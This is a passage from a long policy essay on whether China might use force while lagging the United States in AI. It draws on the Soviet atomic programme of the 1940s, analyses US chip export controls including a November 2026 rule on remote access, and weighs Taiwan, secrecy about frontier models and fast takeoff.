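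About half of those people were mining uranium or prospecting for it. Spies could supply a design but not the material, and in August 1945 Soviet leaders didn't know where they would get it. A Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. Then the first reactor for making plutonium broke down and stood idle for a year. The designers copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to be quick, but much of the delay came from producing the plutonium.

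Theft also works badly when the victim's own approach is wrong. Fuchs passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb that turned out to be unworkable. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, reports that Soviet physicists kept trying to build a bomb from these ideas until early 1954. They found a workable design themselves and tested it in November 1955, three years after the Americans tested theirs.

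### How long each side expected the monopoly to last

In September 1946 the journalist Alexander Werth asked Stalin whether the American monopoly on the atomic bomb was a threat to peace. Stalin (1946), in *Answers to the Questions Posed by A. Werth*, agreed that it was, but said that the monopoly "cannot continue for long", a plain statement that he expected the Soviet Union to catch up.

But Stalin was speaking for publication. *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State* (Durbrow, 1946) is a cable to Washington that translates the same answers from the Soviet press. Stalin wanted the Americans to believe that the bomb gave them no leverage, so he had reason to call the monopoly short-lived whatever he privately thought. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, went further in 1947, nearly two years before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Time's *Atomic Age* quotes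 him as saying that the bomb had "long since ceased to be a secret".

Secret plans are better evidence. The Wilson Center's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946) is a top-secret order from that June, bearing Stalin's name, which required a plutonium bomb to be ready for testing by January 1, 1948. The Soviet government was therefore planning for a lag of about two and a half years. American and British intelligence expected a much longer one:

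| Forecast | First Soviet bomb | Lag after the first American test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet government, 1946 | January 1948 | 2½ years |
| CIA, 1948, earliest possible date | mid-1950 | 5 years |
| British intelligence | January 1951 | 5½ years |
| CIA, 1948, most probable date | mid-1953 | 8 years |
| What happened | August 1949 | 4 years |

The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Truman the agency's two dates for a Soviet bomb in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948). CIA analysts repeated them on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) explains that the analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. They also expected Western export restrictions to slow the programme.

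American analysts had evidence that the Soviet Union was closer to a bomb than they estimated. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, was producing 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal. The analysts discounted this because they believed the Soviet Union couldn't have that much uranium. They also based their timetable on the American project, which left out the help the Soviet Union got from spies and from knowing that a bomb would work.

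By contrast, Kurchatov's forecast for the Soviet project was too optimistic, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss its dates. Fear may have contributed. Soviet scientists later told a story, which Holloway doubts, that Beria had drawn up a list of punishments in case the first test failed. People who fear their ruler may promise early dates, which may make the ruler too confident of catching up. That confidence would make an attack less likely at first, but each missed deadline would weaken the effect.

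In the summer of 1948, the CIA's estimate implied that Moscow would not have a bomb for another five years. Moscow's original plan had called for one six months earlier. The United States misjudged the Soviet Union's confidence as well as its progress, even though it understood the technology better than anyone else.

### Why Stalin did not attack

The Soviet Union had almost no way to remove the American advantage by force. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the monopoly years, notes that the Soviets lacked both a strategic air force and an ocean-going navy, so they could not reach American bomb factories. In the earlier worked example, a lagging state with no hope of catching up still holds back if an attack has less than a one-in-three chance of working, and Stalin's chance was close to zero.

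The Soviet army could have taken Western Europe. It had about 175 divisions, roughly 30 to 35 of them already in Eastern Europe, while the British estimated in March 1949 that Western forces could muster ten. American planners expected it to overrun the continent in about six months, and some expected it to take only two. Such a war would have been indirectly preventive, because Stalin would have gained Europe's industry before the American arsenal grew. The United States had two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, so if Stalin had wanted to fight for Europe, 1946 would have been a much better year than 1949.

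The expectation of catching up could have restrained Stalin. A ruler who never expected to have a bomb might have been tempted to attack before the American arsenal grew, while one who expected a bomb by 1948 could let the opportunity pass. But Holloway doesn't describe Stalin considering such a war and rejecting it because a Soviet bomb was coming, and Stalin had many other reasons for restraint.

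The Soviet Union was exhausted, and much of its European territory was in ruins. Its army was also more useful as a threat than in an attack. As long as it could take Western Europe, the United States could not exploit its atomic monopoly without risking the continent. *Gomulka's Memorandum of a Conversation with Stalin* (Gomulka, 1945) records that Stalin privately told the Polish communist leader Władysław Gomułka in November 1945 that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars and that the Western armies had no will to fight. Stalin didn't mention a Soviet bomb, but he would hardly have discussed his most secret project with a visitor.

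The American monopoly was also weaker than it looked. Until mid-1948 the United States had only 30 to 35 aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble each bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack late that year, no crew hit its target. A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that bombing 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, finds fragmentary evidence that Soviet planners in 1950 thought the same. In the worked example, the lagging state would also never attack if it lost 0.2 a year or less by being behind, instead of 0.3.

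But *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes part of Stalin's restraint to the American nuclear monopoly itself, because Soviet leaders privately feared a nuclear strike if war broke out. Stalin gave up a request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew from Iran in 1946 and dropped demands on Turkey when the West resisted. Few Soviet documents show how the leaders made these decisions, so this explanation depends largely on how well it fits their behaviour. If it is right, being behind made Stalin more careful, and he might have been just as careful if he had not expected to get a bomb.

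Stalin also thought he had time. Despite some American talk of preventive war, he did not expect an attack soon. He thought the next great war would come in 20 or 30 years, after Germany and Japan had recovered. Even a bomb that took eight years to build would arrive long before then, so a delay of a year or two was no reason to panic. He prepared for that war by investing in rockets, radar and jet engines as well as the bomb.

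If Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that the Soviet Union could never build a bomb, Stalin would still have had no means of destroying the American programme, a ruined country to rebuild and a large army in the middle of Europe. He might have considered seizing the rest of the continent more seriously, but war would probably still have looked like a bad idea. The expectation of catching up therefore explains only a small part of his restraint. It explains much better why he devoted enormous resources to a bomb when his country was short of almost everything.

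### Pressure without war

On June 24, 1948, the Soviet Union cut the land routes between western Germany and Berlin, where American, British and French forces occupied the western half. If Stalin expected to have an atomic bomb soon, he had good reason to postpone a confrontation until then. He went ahead because the Western powers were strengthening their part of Germany and he would have lost too much by waiting. Expecting to catch up may make a state willing to postpone a war without making it willing to postpone every lesser confrontation.

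Stalin took care to limit the danger. Berlin was isolated, and Soviet forces made few preparations for a wider war. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning, although they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. When the Americans flew supplies into the blockaded city, Stalin accepted defeat rather than shoot down the planes.

Holloway thinks the American bomb made Soviet policy both more cautious and more stubborn. He explains in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin believed a single concession would convince Washington that nuclear pressure worked and lead to further demands. Soviet diplomats therefore became harder to deal with after Hiroshima. Expecting to catch up could strengthen this tendency, because a state that thinks its weakness is temporary won't want to concede something it could defend in three years. The result may be fewer wars but more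 crises, any of which could escalate.

Catching up didn't make Stalin more peaceful either. In September 1949, four weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, Moscow told North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, not to invade the South. In January 1950 Stalin told Kim he was now willing to help. Holloway thinks the communist victory in China had more to do with this change than the bomb did, since the Soviet Union had made enough plutonium for only three bombs by the end of 1949. Still, the case gives little support to the idea that a lagging state becomes more peaceful once it catches up.

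### How AI differs

Stalin's restraint came after the American breakthrough, when, in Bas and Coe's model, a lagging state has good reason to wait. The worry about superintelligence is that China might attack before the United States has it. The 1940s offer almost no evidence about that risk, because before July 1945 the Soviet Union was America's ally, was fighting Germany for most of that time and didn't appreciate what the bomb would mean.

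Bombs are also easy to count if a spy can get the figures. In July 1945 Soviet agents reported that Los Alamos had 6.5 kilograms of plutonium and that a bomb needed five, so the Americans had enough for one plutonium bomb. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what one bomb could do. A Chinese spy could count American chips, but the number of chips wouldn't show how good the next model would be or what it could do to China. Catching up was also visible. An American weather plane's flight from Japan to Alaska on September 3, 1949, led to the discovery of the Soviet test, according to the National Security Archive. Training a powerful AI model produces no radioactive dust for another country to detect.

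The Soviet Union could survive a lag of four years because atomic bombs were still few and fairly small. Holloway describes a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory, which estimated that the United States could not have won a war with the roughly 1,000 bombs it had in 1953. By 1957, with perhaps 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, it could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. A four-year lag would therefore have been far more dangerous in 1957 than in 1949. If AI advances as fast as some people expect, a lag of a few months could be as dangerous as a four-year lag would have been in 1957.

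The atomic bomb didn't help physicists design a better one. The Americans still had to work out the hydrogen bomb themselves, and their arsenal grew only as fast as factories could produce the material for it. Soviet engineers could therefore spend four years copying a 1945 design and still end up with a valuable weapon. When Chinese leaders debated entering the Korean War in 1950, those in favour argued that the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from using theirs, although the American arsenal was many times larger. A few bombs were enough to make an enemy hesitate. But if a leader's AI were improving itself, a rival that reproduced a four-year-old model might gain no deterrent from it, and would be further behind than when it started.

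## Could export controls make the lagging state more likely to use force?

If China is holding back from an attack because it expects to catch up in AI, export controls could make an attack more likely by making catching up harder. The United States has restricted China's supply of chips since October 2022. Compute is the scarce material in AI, so a lagging state can steal a model or work out a method and still lack the chips to use either at scale. The Soviet Union had a similar problem in 1945, when its spies had the design of the American plutonium bomb but its factories needed years to produce the plutonium.

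### Why compute is the hardest part to copy

A thief can copy a stolen AI model for almost nothing, and each copy works as well as the original, but copying a stolen chip requires its blueprints and a factory that could make it. Spies could not steal everything needed to produce the most advanced chips. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) lists what the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) needs to make them. TSMC's best production lines use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and it depends on two German firms for their light sources and optics. The industry also needs American design software and Japanese chemicals.

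Pham and Scholten put China's share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 15 percent and the American share at 74 percent. The Federal Reserve considers the data uncertain, but Pham and Scholten doubt that measurement error could explain the whole gap. If the figures count chips by location, China's share excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

With a difference that large, a follower that stole the leader's model would fall behind again. Suppose it steals the model on January 1 but has only a fifth of the leader's compute, and that research speeds up with the square root of compute. The leader's research would then go 2.2 times as fast. By the end of the year, the follower would have made as much progress as the leader made in a little over five months, leaving it more than six months behind. If export controls had halved the follower's compute, to a tenth of the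 leader's, it would be about eight months behind. The square root is a guess. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, the follower would be nearly ten months behind even without the halving.

### American controls before November 2026

American policy has tightened overall, but not steadily. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even for use in another country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

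In January 2026 the US government loosened its export policy on somewhat older chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell China Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a supplier may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American users. By June, according to Pham and Scholten, Washington had cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies. The ban on selling China the most advanced chips remained.

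Chinese companies could still rent those chips. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Beijing could therefore use a data center in Malaysia to train a model on Nvidia chips it could not legally buy.

Reuters reviewed the internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese customers, and found about $13.3 billion in deals, deposits and loans in 2024 and 2025 (*Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals*, The Straits Times, 2026). A Singapore unit of Alibaba had paid billions in refundable deposits and had agreements for computing capacity through 2028.

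### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a new rule on November 16, 2026, to end most of this renting. The official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, which was November 19. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that it took effect immediately.

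The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. BIS will review applications case by case. A data centre also needs a licence if it adds Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or risk losing future access to American chips. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

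Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. KIberblick converts the limit to about 750 H100 chips or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, and data centres that work together over a network count as one.

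The allowance is useful but small. If a copy of Kimi K3 needs 24 H100s to run comfortably, 750 H100s could run 31 copies. The final training run of DeepSeek's 2024 model, V3, used about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would take about five months on 750 chips. A developer could therefore still train a model of that size on rented chips under the limit, but a model as large as K3 would take far longer.

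The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on to China. American companies operating in those countries do not need a licence if they report their shipments. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have TSMC make their chips. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is for a data centre, and therefore restricted, and the rule leaves designers with fewer ways to prove otherwise.

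The rental market may already be reacting. The Business Times reported in late November that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of one of Nvidia's newest chips had fallen 7 percent since the end of October.

The same newspaper's sources expect the rule to delay new Chinese models. Z.ai needs a lot of compute to finish training GLM-5.5, which it designed with about three trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4. KIberblick calculates that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, would not appear until mid-2027 if losing overseas computing power made the company release models yearly instead of every six months. If each Moonshot model were still as far behind American models at release, a yearly schedule would add about three months to the company's average lag, because its newest model would be six months old on average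 instead of three.

These forecasts come from insiders, and a company that wants the rule softened has some reason to exaggerate the harm. BIS may also grant licences. But distillation, which lets developers get more out of scarce compute, is becoming harder too, so a Chinese adviser in late 2026 would see two routes to catching up narrowing at once.

### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *When Trade Leads to War* (2022) that the effect of trade dependence on the risk of war depends on whether the dependent state's leaders expect the trade to continue. He thinks liberals can be right that trade makes war less likely because war would end it, and realists can be right that a dependent state may fight to secure what it needs. Leaders who expect trade to continue accept their dependence and behave moderately,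 because trade makes their country richer and eventually stronger. If they come to expect a cut-off, they foresee economic decline and then military decline, and force becomes more attractive.

Copeland wrote in August 2022 that China got more than 90 percent of its high-tech chips from Taiwan, and that its whole prospect of catching up with the United States depended on them. He compared this dependence to Japan's reliance on foreign oil before the American embargo of 1941.

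Beijing's expectations about its future chip supply can differ from current shipments. Alibaba's agreements with Megaspeed suggest that in 2024 and 2025 at least one large Chinese company expected to have American chips until 2028. The H200 licences may have raised that expectation earlier in the year, but the November rule must have lowered it, even though the data centres have until February to comply. In Copeland's theory, China would be less likely to use force if it had few chips but good prospects of getting more than if it had plenty but expected an embargo.

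For most goods, the decline caused by losing a supplier is slower growth, which a government can tolerate for a while. But a shortage of AI chips could leave China behind just as the leader's advantage became permanent. The stakes would therefore be higher than in most of the trade disputes that Copeland's theory covers.

The argument also assumes that force could remedy the shortage of chips, and this assumption is weaker. A state that needs oil can conquer an oil field, but China would gain no chips by bombing data centres in Texas. Such an attack could only reduce the American lead. To obtain chips by force, China would have to target Taiwan.

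Copeland concludes, more hopefully, that the United States can improve China's expectations because they depend on American decisions. He advised the Biden administration to assure Beijing that it would continue to receive chips from Taiwan, even if the West withheld the Dutch machines for making them.

Two months later the administration began restricting the chips. China has not attacked Taiwan or an American data centre in the four years since, which counts against any version of the theory in which controls quickly lead to war. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Chinese companies could still rent the restricted chips, so Beijing's expectations of catching up may never have fallen very far. A strictly enforced ban on renting would be a better test.

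The political scientist Gartzke doubts that Copeland's emphasis on the future adds much, because leaders who refrain from war to protect trade are always thinking of future trade, whether or not they trade with the other country now. If so, Copeland's theory is less original, but this wouldn't weaken the argument about chips, which only requires that expected access matters. Gartzke also observes that in theories of this kind, trade restrains states but doesn't remove their desire to fight. So China would need some reason to fight besides the loss of chips, such as its claim to Taiwan or a fear of American superintelligence.

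The earlier worked example can include both effects. There, the lagging state attacks when its confidence in catching up falls below 37 percent, and its losses from an attack are 2. Suppose 0.5 of those losses is foreign chips and other technology that a war would cut off. A complete embargo cuts them off in peacetime, so the losses from an attack fall to 1.5 and the threshold rises to 55 percent. A government that was 60 percent confident would still hold back. If the embargo also lowered its confidence to 50 percent, it would attack, although neither change alone would have been enough.

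### The case that controls keep the peace

Export controls may weaken China and so make it less able to attack. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of export controls, quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as hoping that the controls would "over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". In the worked example, controls that cut an attack's chance of success from 50 percent to 30 percent would be enough to prevent it, as Stalin's poor chances would have been enough to prevent his.

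Export controls reduce the chance of success more for some kinds of attack than for others. A state with fewer chips can run fewer AI agents to look for weaknesses in a rival's networks, so controls should make sabotage by cyberattack harder. This is useful because expecting to catch up does little to discourage sabotage. But China already has missiles that can reach American data centres, and those missiles don't need Nvidia's latest chips to work.

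Controls also tend to work slowly, because they restrict new chips while the ones already in China keep running for years. Suppose controls reduced the growth of Chinese compute from 100 percent a year to 50 percent. After one year China would have 75 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after three years 42 percent. In Powell's model, gradual changes like this need not cause a war, even if the total change is large. The slow pace also gives China time to adjust, as it did to earlier controls by renting chips abroad, getting more out of the chips it had and building its own.

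However, a slow decline is reassuring only if it doesn't end in something irreversible. A compute gap that grew steadily for five years could turn into a sudden shift in power when the leader reached superintelligence. Expecting this, the lagging state's leaders might feel that time is running out and act while they still can, a cause of war that *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, a ChinaTalk podcast episode about the history of sanctions, calls "temporal claustrophobia."

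The best argument for controls may be that they push China to make its own chips, which would give it a way to catch up that no foreign government could block. Khalid (2026), in *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, cites an analysis that found China's makers of chip equipment far more advanced than anyone would have expected a few years earlier. Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen, where it aims to produce 7-nanometre chips on a commercial scale as early as 2026. Pham and Scholten also report rapid growth in Huawei's revenue from AI chips.

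For comparison, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2020 was a 7-nanometre product, so these factories would be several years behind TSMC even if they met their schedule. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites reports that controls have left Chinese chipmakers short of equipment, with severe bottlenecks and too few usable chips. Producing more chips can partly make up for their lower quality, but not if many are faulty. According to Pham and Scholten, credible assessments suggest that China won't build a working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030.

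Chinese leaders could find this timetable fairly reassuring if they expect superintelligence in the late 2030s, but a machine that might work in 2030 would be little comfort if they expect superintelligence in 2028. Controls could therefore leave China more secure in the long run but more nervous until its own factories can replace what it has lost.

### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan for reasons much older than AI, and its leaders might use force there even if the island made no chips. The question here is whether cutting China off from advanced chips adds to their motive.

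Export controls could give China more reason to seize Taiwan's chip factories. Copeland reports that in June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist called for an invasion to take them if Washington imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. Pham and Scholten agree that an invasion would make sense if TSMC could run on Taiwanese supplies alone, because China could jump to the technological frontier by capturing it.

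TSMC's plants could not keep running after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because their machines need foreign parts, materials and software, and those supplies would stop. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Mark Liu, a former TSMC chairman, has said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". Copeland adds that the fighting could destroy the plants by accident, and that sanctions as severe as those on Russia would devastate China's economy. So a lagging state that wanted to catch up would probably set itself back by invading.

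China behaved cautiously after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. It held large military exercises and fired missiles, but it restricted trade largely in farm products and did not restrict Taiwanese chips. This was before the American export controls, when China had more access to chips to lose.

Disabling Taiwan's chip factories is easier than capturing them, and it could appeal to a state that had given up on getting the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations argues in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that American AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain. As long as the United States and China both rely on TSMC, an attack on it would hurt them both. If export controls left only the United States and its allies with access to the best chips, the same attack would mostly hurt the leader.

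Even so, destroying TSMC would be a slow way to catch up, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. If American compute stopped growing after an attack and Chinese factories increased China's by 30 percent a year, China would need about six years to match the United States, starting from an American share of 74 percent and a Chinese share of 15 percent. It would take longer if TSMC's new plant in Arizona and other American factories kept producing. An attack on Taiwan would therefore do little to stop a breakthrough a year away. China would also lose its supply of the less advanced Taiwanese chips it uses in its phones, cars and exports.

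A blockade would be more flexible, since China could stop chip exports without damaging the factories and then offer to let them resume, perhaps in return for a share of the chips. Pham and Scholten expect the countries that supply the industry to respond by cutting off more of what China needs, but a blockade could still tempt a government that wanted to bargain rather than fight.

Domestic chipmaking makes China more confident of catching up, which should make an attack on American AI less likely. But Pham and Scholten warn that it also removes a reason not to attack Taiwan, because a self-sufficient China would lose less if foreign supplies stopped. Which effect is larger depends on whether China's fear of American AI or its desire for Taiwan is the stronger motive, and outsiders can't measure either well.

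Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, considers having the United States and its allies tighten restrictions on chipmaking tools, extending them well below the most advanced level, so that China would still depend on imported chips and have more to lose from a war. He acknowledges that this could be costly. Copeland similarly advises continuing to sell China chips while withholding the machines to make them, although he wants to reassure Beijing and Pottinger wants to deter it. Both aims require that China actually gets chips, but the more it gets, the smaller the American lead in compute.

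### Which features of controls matter most?

If the expectation of catching up does restrain China, much should depend on how soon a control takes effect compared with how soon China can replace what it loses. The November rule gives data centres 90 days, while China is at least three years from a working extreme ultraviolet machine. A longer phase-out would make a sudden fall in Chinese confidence less likely by giving Chinese companies time to move work to domestic chips, but it would also give them time to finish the models that the United States wants to prevent.

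Whether a control can be reversed probably matters as much. China can wait out a control that it expects to end, or bargain it away. Pham and Scholten recommend expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. American controls often change, but for reasons that Beijing can't easily predict. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to its press release. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* quotes a former State Department official who concluded that the Commerce Department had resisted it to the end. If policy depends on which officials prevail in Washington, China can hope for relief but can't be sure that good behaviour would bring it.

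China can also force changes to the controls. According to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the two governments agreed to a one-year truce in October 2025. China suspended new restrictions on rare earths, metals that many industries need, and the United States suspended a rule on affiliates of restricted companies. President Trump suggested in November 2026 that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A state that can get concessions by withholding metals has much less need to attack. If the United States found other suppliers and China lost this leverage, the same chip controls would become more dangerous.

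Whether broad or narrow controls are more likely to provoke China depends on what it fears. Broad controls harm the whole economy, which matters most in Copeland's theory, and leave China with less trade to lose by invading Taiwan. By that standard the November rule is fairly restrained, because online shops can keep renting chips for their recommendations. But a government afraid of superintelligence would care far more about training its best models than about online shopping, so a narrow control on the computing used for training could damage its confidence more than a broad tariff would.

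The stated purpose should matter least, since Chinese officials already distrust American explanations and can judge a control by its terms, but careless wording can still do harm. The November rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following a presidential order that replaced the older term. It also says it is intended to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips, and lists weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among its reasons. American lawyers will understand that "Super Intelligence" includes ordinary chatbots, but an official in Beijing who was already worried about lock-in could reasonably read the rule as a public commitment to prevent China from obtaining superintelligence.

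## What if secrecy hides the leader's progress, or progress suddenly speeds up?

When an American laboratory trains a model in secret, the model is harder to copy, and the lagging state has to guess how far behind it is. The effect of export controls is easier to estimate because the controls are public. Officials in Beijing can read the November rule, count the chips they stand to lose and estimate how far it will set them back. A sudden acceleration in AI research would make it even harder to copy the leader's models and judge the size of the gap.

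### How much secrecy slows a follower

A follower cannot distil a model that the leader never offers to users, and it cannot steal weights that the leader guards well enough. It would then have to rely on its own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a way to estimate how slow that would be. In its model, a follower advances partly through its own research, at speed a, and partly through diffusion from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

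ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In the simplest version of the model, about 80 percent of the follower's progress then comes from diffusion. If secrecy ended all diffusion, the follower would move at speed a and need about 29 months to catch a stopped leader. A leader that kept going would pull away, because the follower would progress at only a fifth of its former pace.

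The 80 percent figure is calculated from the assumed lag and catch-up time, not measured, and it changes considerably with the lag. If the follower were eight months behind and still needed 12 months to catch up, ending diffusion would raise the wait to 19 months. If it were four months behind with the same catch-up time, the wait would rise to more than five years. Secrecy would most delay a follower that stays very close to the leader while doing little research of its own.

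American laboratories already withhold some of their best work. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. Chinese researchers could learn from the manuscripts that such a model was possible and roughly how good it was, but they couldn't query it. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model for cybersecurity and biomedical research.

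In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they did not announce a pause, but said that they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

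A Chinese official who read that statement would learn that American AI had discovered something important about codes, but not which codes, or whether American intelligence could now read Chinese military traffic. A promise that the public was safe would not answer those questions. Beijing would have learned less from complete silence, but it might also have been less worried.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about the balance of power. Secret cyberattacks add to the problem, because a state could enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then expect to win. A state might instead overestimate its rival and, as *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes, invest too much in capability and too little in safety. The same mistake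 could make a lagging state wrongly think it can no longer catch up.

### Should the leader protect its models better?

The best-known case for locking down the laboratories is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, which includes *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argued that American companies' lead in algorithms might soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and that weak security would hand this lead to China. North Korea and Iran could steal models too, and might use them to develop biological weapons. Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead large enough to let the United States slow down. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months making a dangerous system safer, but with only two months it would probably feel that it had to race.

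Delaney lists the opposite policy, advising American laboratories not to seek the highest level of security, as an option for people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race. Rivals could then see what the laboratories were doing, and their cyberattacks would be more likely to work, so they would have less reason to use missiles. For people who prefer the race, the options include hardening the data centres and learning to train models across many sites.

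Weak security would also help the fast follower keep expecting to catch up. China has less to fear from an American breakthrough if it expects to steal the weights within weeks. So better security might prevent thefts and some sabotage but make a more serious attack more attractive.

That is a real cost of better security, but it doesn't justify leaving the weights unprotected. The United States can't expose them to Chinese intelligence alone, and stealing a dangerous model wouldn't make a criminal group more restrained. Leaving the weights exposed would also reassure Beijing only if it believed it could keep stealing them. Chinese spies would have to consider that the Americans might tighten security just before the model that mattered, or plant a corrupted copy for them to find.

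The United States might instead protect the weights and reveal what the models can do, for example by letting foreign inspectors watch tests. This would prevent an attack based on a false alarm. But it would not deter a government that correctly learned it could no longer catch up, and might make that government more likely to attack. Inspectors may also learn things that would help their government in a war. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who think this risk is one reason arms control agreements are so rare.

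### When silence calms and when it alarms

A breakthrough that nobody outside the laboratory knows about cannot provoke an attack. If an American company built a much better AI researcher tomorrow and kept it secret, Chinese leaders would still believe they were some months behind, and might go on believing it until the American lead was too large to challenge. Such secrecy would prevent a war by removing the lagging state's chance to start one, but it would leave that state worse off.

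It also has to be nearly perfect. In the earlier worked example, a government that expected a secret breakthrough to ruin its chances of catching up attacked once it thought such a breakthrough was about 66 percent likely. Suppose that it starts at 25 percent, and then the leading American laboratories stop publishing and delay their next models. If it thinks they would do this 80 percent of the time after a breakthrough and 10 percent of the time otherwise, its estimate rises to

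(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 73 percent,

and it attacks. But if the laboratories had always been secretive, and went quiet 60 percent of the time for ordinary commercial reasons, the same silence would raise its estimate only to 31 percent.

So a change in secrecy should alarm a rival more than a high but constant level of it. This is a problem for the leader, which has most reason to become more secretive just when it has something new to hide. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the transition to much faster progress, after huge private investment or a government takeover. A Chinese analyst who had read it would know to look for companies going quiet as a sign of that transition.

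*Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of competing AI teams, gives some formal support to the view that ignorance can be safer. In the model, which *AI arms race* summarises, more information can raise the risk of disaster. However, the danger comes from teams that skimp on safety to win. No team can attack another, so the result does not show whether secrecy prevents wars.

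### What the same lag means at ten times the speed

In a fast takeoff, AI would go from roughly human-level to far more capable within weeks or months, because AI systems would be doing the AI research. A lag that matters little today could then leave the follower unable to catch up.

Suppose capability triples each year. If a follower is eight months behind, the leader's AI is about twice as capable (3^(8/12) ≈ 2). If progress runs ten times faster, the same eight-month lead equals 80 months of progress at the old pace, and the leader's AI is about 1,500 times as capable (3^(80/12) ≈ 1,500). The follower would have to be within 24 days of the leader to keep the leader's AI only about twice as capable.

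| Speed of progress | Gap at a lag of eight months | Lag that keeps the gap at about 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's pace | 2 | 8 months |
| Twice as fast | 4 | 4 months |
| Three times | 9 | 81 days |
| Five times | 39 | 49 days |
| Ten times | 1,500 | 24 days |

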